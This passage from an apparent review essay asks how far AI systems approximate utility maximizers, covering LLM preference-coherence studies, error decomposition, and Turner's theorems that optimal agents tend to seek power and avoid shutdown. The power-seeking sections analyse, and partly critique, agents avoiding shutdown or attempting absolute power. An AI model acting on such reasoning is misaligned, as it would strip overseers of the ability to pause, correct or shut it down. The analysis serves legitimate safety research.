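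Combining answers from the two orders can also conceal an inconsistency. For fares within a dollar of each other, the booking system would split its answers evenly, and the fitted utilities would make it look indifferent. Indifference fairly describes how little it loses, but order alone still determines 60% of its choices. Some language models behave like this. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first of two options, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias.

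Forcing a choice can create apparent preferences too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently rated them as equal regardless of nationality. When the scale had no midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. At least some of the ranking may therefore come from how the model breaks ties. But tie-breaking alone would not explain a rate of ten to one, since ten lives against one is not a tie for a model that values all lives equally.

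### Testing preferences outside the original questions

Several studies in 2026 checked whether the preferences carry over to new questions and tasks. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about free speech might run from a ban on all criticism of the government to full legal protection for it. They kept 100 ladders and asked models to choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating every question 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should choose each step at least as often as the one below it.

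When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had choice rates that never fell from one step to the next. A model might choose step 4 over an unrelated statement more often than it chose step 5 over the same statement, even though it preferred step 5 to step 4.

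The size of this failure depends on how one counts. A sequence fails if it dips at any of its six upward steps, however slightly. If dips occurred independently at about 8% of steps, roughly 60% of sequences would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a smooth upward trend fits most sequences well, so many of the dips must be small. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignored the ladder and always chose the unrelated statement would pass every time.

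Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no clear improvement with model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, 25.3% of sequences had no dip for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. It also raised the figure for two of the three other models tested both with and without reasoning, but lowered it for the third, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

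Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured inconsistency in dollars. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked both how much the person would pay for a single item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay $500 for one flight and $450 for another, and both cost $400, the price of the first would have to rise by $50 to make the two equally attractive.

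Ford and colleagues then found the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. The models were judging another person's preferences, so their answers do not show what they would pursue themselves. But a company's software that relied on these judgments would sometimes book a different room depending on how the company had phrased the question.

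The study also illustrates Simon's complaint about statistical significance. Of the six models, Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest statistically significant inconsistencies but the largest error for hotels. It probably had so few significant inconsistencies because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a gap harder to distinguish from chance. A researcher who counted only significant inconsistencies could have mistaken it for the most coherent model.

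A model can also have very consistent preferences that hardly affect its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

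If the models were maximizing the fitted utilities, they should have tried harder when promised outcomes they preferred. Judges who did not see the promises chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they produced after a direct request for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The promises did have some effect, since the work got worse when the promised outcome was plainly harmful. An observer who saw only the first test would have called these models close to maximizers and wrongly predicted how they would respond to incentives.

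### Systematic and random errors

The studies above ask whether a model's choices fit together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead start from tasks with a known right answer and ask what kind of mistakes models make. They split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a traveller wants to arrive at noon. One booking system always chooses a flight that lands three hours late. Another chooses flights that land three hours early or three hours late, equally often. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's "error-incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second.

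The distinction matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes systematic errors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the study, had earlier questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent" and noted that humans are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. If AI systems are similar, their failures should resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

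Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but long attempts also had a larger random share than short attempts at the same question, though they were about as accurate.

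In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The share of error that was random fell with size on easy questions, but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small neural networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced their systematic error faster than their random error, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

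*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the paper's measure of incoherence, the random share of the error, does not reflect the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever departs from its target. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the Hot Mess paper's conclusion does not follow from its experiments.

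The first objection rules out using the random share to measure how close a system is to being a maximizer. Applying Simon's principle requires knowing the total error, and a model can have a larger random share simply because its systematic errors have shrunk. The split is still useful once the total is known, because the two kinds of error have different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. But a system that acts in the world often gets only one attempt, as when it sends an email or deletes a file, so it cannot reduce its random error by averaging.

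Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to training that rewards the right goal, as they believe it did for the tasks they tested. If developers reward the wrong goal, better training removes random errors but not those caused by the difference between the rewarded and intended goals. The researchers expect that difference to cause most of the errors that more capable models make in such cases.

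## Which predictions about maximizers hold for AI systems that only come close

Suppose a developer knows what an AI system's goal is and finds that the system loses little by that standard. Arguments about advanced AI often continue like this:

1. An agent that maximized expected utility for this goal would do A.
2. This system nearly maximizes expected utility for this goal.
3. So this system will probably do A.

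The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because neither compares A with its alternatives.

### The gap test

An ε-optimal system always picks an option within ε of the best one. It is therefore guaranteed to do A if and only if every option without A is worse than the best by more than ε. Otherwise, it could pick an option without A and still be ε-optimal.

Suppose an AI agent has to finish a large computing job and ε is 1.

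| Option | Value | Loss compared with the best | Open to an agent with ε = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get more servers and finish the job | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Improve the code and finish on the present servers | 99.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Give up | 60 | 40 | No |

A full maximizer would get more servers. The nearly maximizing agent will finish the job, but it might do so without getting more servers. If improving the code were worth only 95, we could also safely predict that this agent would get more servers.

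Often a developer knows only that the *average* loss is at most ε. The agent could then give up occasionally, but no more than 2.5% of the time, because giving up loses 40 and 2.5% of 40 is 1. In general, if every alternative to A is worse by at least g, the agent fails to do A with a probability of at most ε/g. This is the kind of bound Simon needed, and the amplification is at most 1/g. For improving the code, ε/g is 2, which puts no limit on the probability. Predicting what the agent will probably do there requires knowing how it chooses between almost equally good options. If it picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, it gets more servers 62% of the time. If it takes whichever option comes first in a list, its choice doesn't depend on their values.

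### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known prediction about maximizers is that advanced AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied this prediction mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward.

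One measure of a state's power is how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever and averages a reward of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking one reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. If shutdown is one of three places where the agent can end up, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six shuffles. With 1,000 other places and no ties, it has the highest reward in one of every 1,001 shuffles. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, at least as many shuffles favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it in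 many environments. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorems cover only optimal policies, though Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to extend further. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended them to ε-optimal policies but warned that ε "may be extremely small", which made the results seem of little practical interest. One result does give an explicit bound. If one action leads to more power than another by some amount δ, it still does so for agents whose loss is below δ. In the example above, δ is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. But this bound applies only to how much power the actions provide. For the agent's choices, Turner proves only that the results for ε-optimal policies approach those for optimal ones as ε goes to zero. At the other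 extreme, if ε is as large as the whole range of rewards, every policy is ε-optimal.

Suppose again that the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that the agent will stay forever either in shutdown or in one of several other states. The table gives the share of reward functions for which, by the gap test, an ε-optimal agent has to avoid shutdown.

| ε | 2 other states | 1,000 other states |
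|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 50% |

With many states to choose from, the prediction holds even if the agent loses a fairly large amount of reward. But if all the rewards were between 0.500 and 0.501, an agent with an ε of 0.01 could accept shutdown under every such reward function. Turner's theorems apply to any set of rewards, so no single ε can work for every set.

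Turner also defines ε as a loss per time step, averaged over the agent's whole future. An hour's pause once a year lowers that average by at most about 0.01% of the range of rewards. A nearly optimal agent may therefore accept a pause for maintenance even when it has to avoid permanent shutdown.

### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it is "retargetable". A retargetable agent's decisions depend on some setting, such as a utility function, and whenever a setting makes it favour a small set of outcomes, each of n rearrangements of that setting makes it favour a larger set. If no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

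The main example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows the chance of survival under four rules for choosing.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
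| Take the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Choose with probability proportional to e raised to the utility | 0.7% | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The averages are the same because each rule's choices depend only on the utilities. Over all the shuffles, each rule chooses the three outcomes equally often, and two of the three involve survival. An agent that ignored utilities and chose at random would also survive two-thirds of the time. The result holds for less rational agents because it hardly depends on rationality. Similarly, Becker argued that demand falls when prices rise even if shoppers buy at random.

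So this version of the prediction depends on whether changing the agent's setting changes where the agent ends up, not on how close the agent is to maximizing. An agent that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. The setting must also control more than the agent's next move. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. If four of them were fatal, an agent whose setting only selected a move would die under most settings.

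The agent must also be capable enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for items elsewhere cannot get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. They add that a trained agent's goal need not be the reward function used to train it. The theorem would then be about training settings, and one would need further evidence about which goals those settings produce.

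### Counting goals and predicting agents

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we learn little about any particular agent by counting shuffled goals. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but luck is not why this person refrains from robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the share of shuffles that favour crime without making this person more likely to commit a crime. An AI system's goals likewise come from its training, not from a random shuffle.

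Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Offering an agent a Dreamland where it counts sheep would then make it harmless. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

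These objections succeed against anyone who treats the share of shuffles as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated them, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffles may be more likely than others. But the objections do not show that training will produce goals compatible with shutdown. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to make extreme goals unlikely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence about behaviour, since the models Zhou and Ackerman tested stated clear preferences but barely acted on them in their work.

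Thorstad's other main objection concerns how much power an agent would seek. Money is useful for most of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In terms of the gap test, robbing the bank would gain him money but lose him more by his own standard. A theorem about keeping options open does not show that an AI system would value human beings so little that it would disempower them.

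*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic, concluding that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney assumes exact expected-utility maximization and shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, since one option might offer more money and another more information. The claim is more useful for prediction when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

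This is also where the gap can be largest. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, with absolute power giving the agent 1 and a failed attempt to gain it giving 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability p and not trying has a utility of u, the gap is p − u. If p is 0.9 and u is 0.5, the gap is 0.4, so an agent with an ε of 0.05 has to make the attempt. If u were 0.87 instead, the gap would be only 0.03, and the agent might not make the attempt, although a full maximizer still would.

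### From errors per step to losses over a whole task

Developers can often measure how frequently a system makes a mistake at a single step, but the gap test requires the loss over a whole task. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, relates the single-step error rate to this loss.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the basic result in 2010. Let q be the probability that the system departs from the expert's action at a given step, in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

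q × T²

The square appears because one mistake can put the system in situations the expert never encountered, where it hasn't learned what to do. A system trained only on good driving, for example, may not have learned how to steer a car back onto the road. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives the bound as follows. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹. If the system fails at every step from then on, it fails at T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying that number by the probability and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most qT², and also at most T.

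The table assumes an error rate of 0.1% per step.

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if the system never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

A system that matches the expert 99.9% of the time is nearly optimal in a ten-step task, but it can lose over a third of the value of a thousand-step task.

One remedy is to let the system act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train it again. With this method, called DAgger, the guaranteed limit on mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method requires an expert who can answer, and it cannot undo irreversible mistakes.

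Longer tasks do not always lead to much larger errors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied systems that learn from an expert in tasks where part of the situation is hidden. Errors grew strongly with the length of the task under simple imitation, and less under DAgger. But experiments from 2024 on similar tasks had found little such growth when the system could represent the expert's behaviour. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore suggests that the main cause may be the system's inability to match the expert rather than a lack of examples, in which case more data would not solve the problem.

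The qT² bound treats each action as either right or wrong, but a robot arm's movements are nearly always slightly off. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in such tasks an error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ if the system sees only the current state. If the system plans k actions at a time and matches the expert over each group, the error grows at most about as fast as (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps, 2²⁰ is about a million, while planning five actions at a time gives 6⁴ = 1,296 and planning ten gives 11² = 121. Choosing each action from a past state instead of the current one gives the same reduction.

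A system with low error in training can still make large errors in use if it reacts abruptly to small changes. Some robot systems translate movements into a limited set of codes. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that certain learned codes fit the expert's movements well but can produce much larger errors in use, because a slightly different situation can lead to a very different movement. Dividing the range of movement into bins instead avoids this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that error may unavoidably depend to some extent on the length of the task, because training on an expert's data shows only that the system matches the expert near the paths the expert took.

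### Inferring goals from a slightly wrong model of people

The gap test also requires knowing how much the system values each option. A system meant to pursue what people want may have to infer their values from their choices, which requires a model of how people choose. One common model is the exponential rule from the Pac-Man table. Under this rule, if x has d more utility than y for someone, the odds that they choose x over y are eᵈ to 1.

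Suppose a driver takes a safe road instead of a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The odds are 999 to 1, so the inferred difference in value is 6.9. At 99.99% it would be 9.2, and at 100% it would be infinite. If the driver would never knowingly take the dangerous road and the 0.1% are missed turns, then a modelling error of a tenth of a percentage point makes the inferred difference 6.9 when it should be infinite. The same error hardly matters for someone who chooses almost evenly, since even a full percentage point, from 50% to 51%, changes the inferred difference by only 0.04.

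In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small error in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. They also found conditions under which the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, making the model more accurate reliably improves the inference, as Simon's principle requires.

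Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. They examine how much people discount the future, among other quantities. Suppose someone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and therefore takes $100 now over $110 next year, which is worth $99 to them. An observer who assumes 95 cents would calculate that the later payment is worth $104.50 to that person, and would have to explain the choice by a motive the person does not have.

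Other errors are less harmful. If people's choices are twice as noisy as the exponential model assumes, every inferred difference is half its true size, but the order of the options is still right. A system that only has to find the best option can still find it, but the gap test might give the wrong result because it depends on the size of the differences.

### What a nearly optimal agent has to know

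Some predictions hold even for agents well short of optimal. Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n steps. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that one can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to have each effect. If the true probability is p, the error is at most

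√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability p, and an agent that will pull it many times must choose between the goal of opening the gate at most k times and the goal of opening it more than k times. A good agent chooses the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches shows roughly what p is. A nearly optimal agent may choose wrongly close to that point, where the two goals are about equally likely. Far from it, the wrong goal would fail much more often than the right one, so the agent has to choose correctly, and the proof relies on this gap.

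The table shows the largest possible error when p is 50%, in percentage points.

| Steps in the longest goals | δ = 0 | δ = 10% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| 101 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent must still have a fairly accurate model of its environment if it can handle long goals. The length of the goals matters more than how close the agent is to optimal. This result holds only if the agent meets that standard on every such goal and can fully observe its environment. A high average score is not enough, since the agent could fail at exactly the goals that involve one part of the environment, such as a lever.

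### Whether an imprecise theory can support further theory

Researchers also disagree about whether a theory of rationality that is only roughly right can support further theory about real AI systems. The dispute arose over "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that aims to explain reasoning and agency. Issa Rice summarized the arguments in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa 2020), and several participants in the dispute replied.

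Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, thinks an imprecise theory is useful only for conclusions about things it directly describes, and that a theory must be precise if two or more levels are to be built on top of it. The theory of rationality would need to support two levels, since it would have to improve our understanding of machine learning, which would then have to improve our understanding of a future advanced system.

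An engineering example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a device works only if all 100 of its parts behave as predicted, and each part does so 99% of the time, independently of the others. The device works 37% of the time, and a machine that needs 100 such devices practically never works. If each part instead fails only once in a million times, the machine works 99% of the time. Computer scientists can stack many levels because each level hardly ever fails, but Shah doubts that a theory of rationality will be that reliable.

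Shah sees some value in imprecise theories. He thinks it was important to correct the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI system, because that idea is directly about the system itself. Richard Ngo also welcomes imprecise theories, but doubts that precise mathematical research is the way to find them. He would prefer the work to draw more on cognitive science.

Rice describes two arguments on the other side. The first is that researchers are still confused about basic matters, such as how an agent should reason about actions it does not take. Clearing up this confusion could help developers foresee many kinds of failure, even if no exact theory results. The second is that a precise theory might let developers build an agent they understand from the ground up, without having to predict what machine learning will produce. Shah's objection applies to the first argument if the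 clearer ideas are still several steps away from real systems. To answer the second, critics have to argue that researchers will not find such a theory or that it would not help.

David Manheim argues that every move to a higher level loses some accuracy, and that whether a theory can support more levels depends on knowing how much is lost, not on how precise the theory is. Physicists can use Newton's physics, though it is less accurate than quantum theory, because they know how large its errors are. Manheim thinks economists are better off with rational agents than with more realistic psychology for the same reason. Both are wrong, but economists can at least begin to work out how wrong the rational agents are, as with Chetty's bounds on labour supply.

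The example of unreliable parts also supports Manheim's view. If three copies of a part each fail 1% of the time, independently, and the device goes with the majority, it is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Engineers can therefore build reliable machines from unreliable parts if they know how often the parts fail and whether they fail together. The bounds on imitation errors provide a figure of this kind for one narrow type of system. Shah could reply that nobody has such figures for theories of reasoning in general.

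Vanessa Kosoy suggests that if researchers cannot prove that a practical system is safe, they could prove that an impractical algorithm is safe, and then give informal arguments and evidence that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Kosoy compares this to Q-learning, which provably converges, and deep Q-learning, a practical method modelled on it that has no such proof. DQN, which never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, is a form of deep Q-learning.
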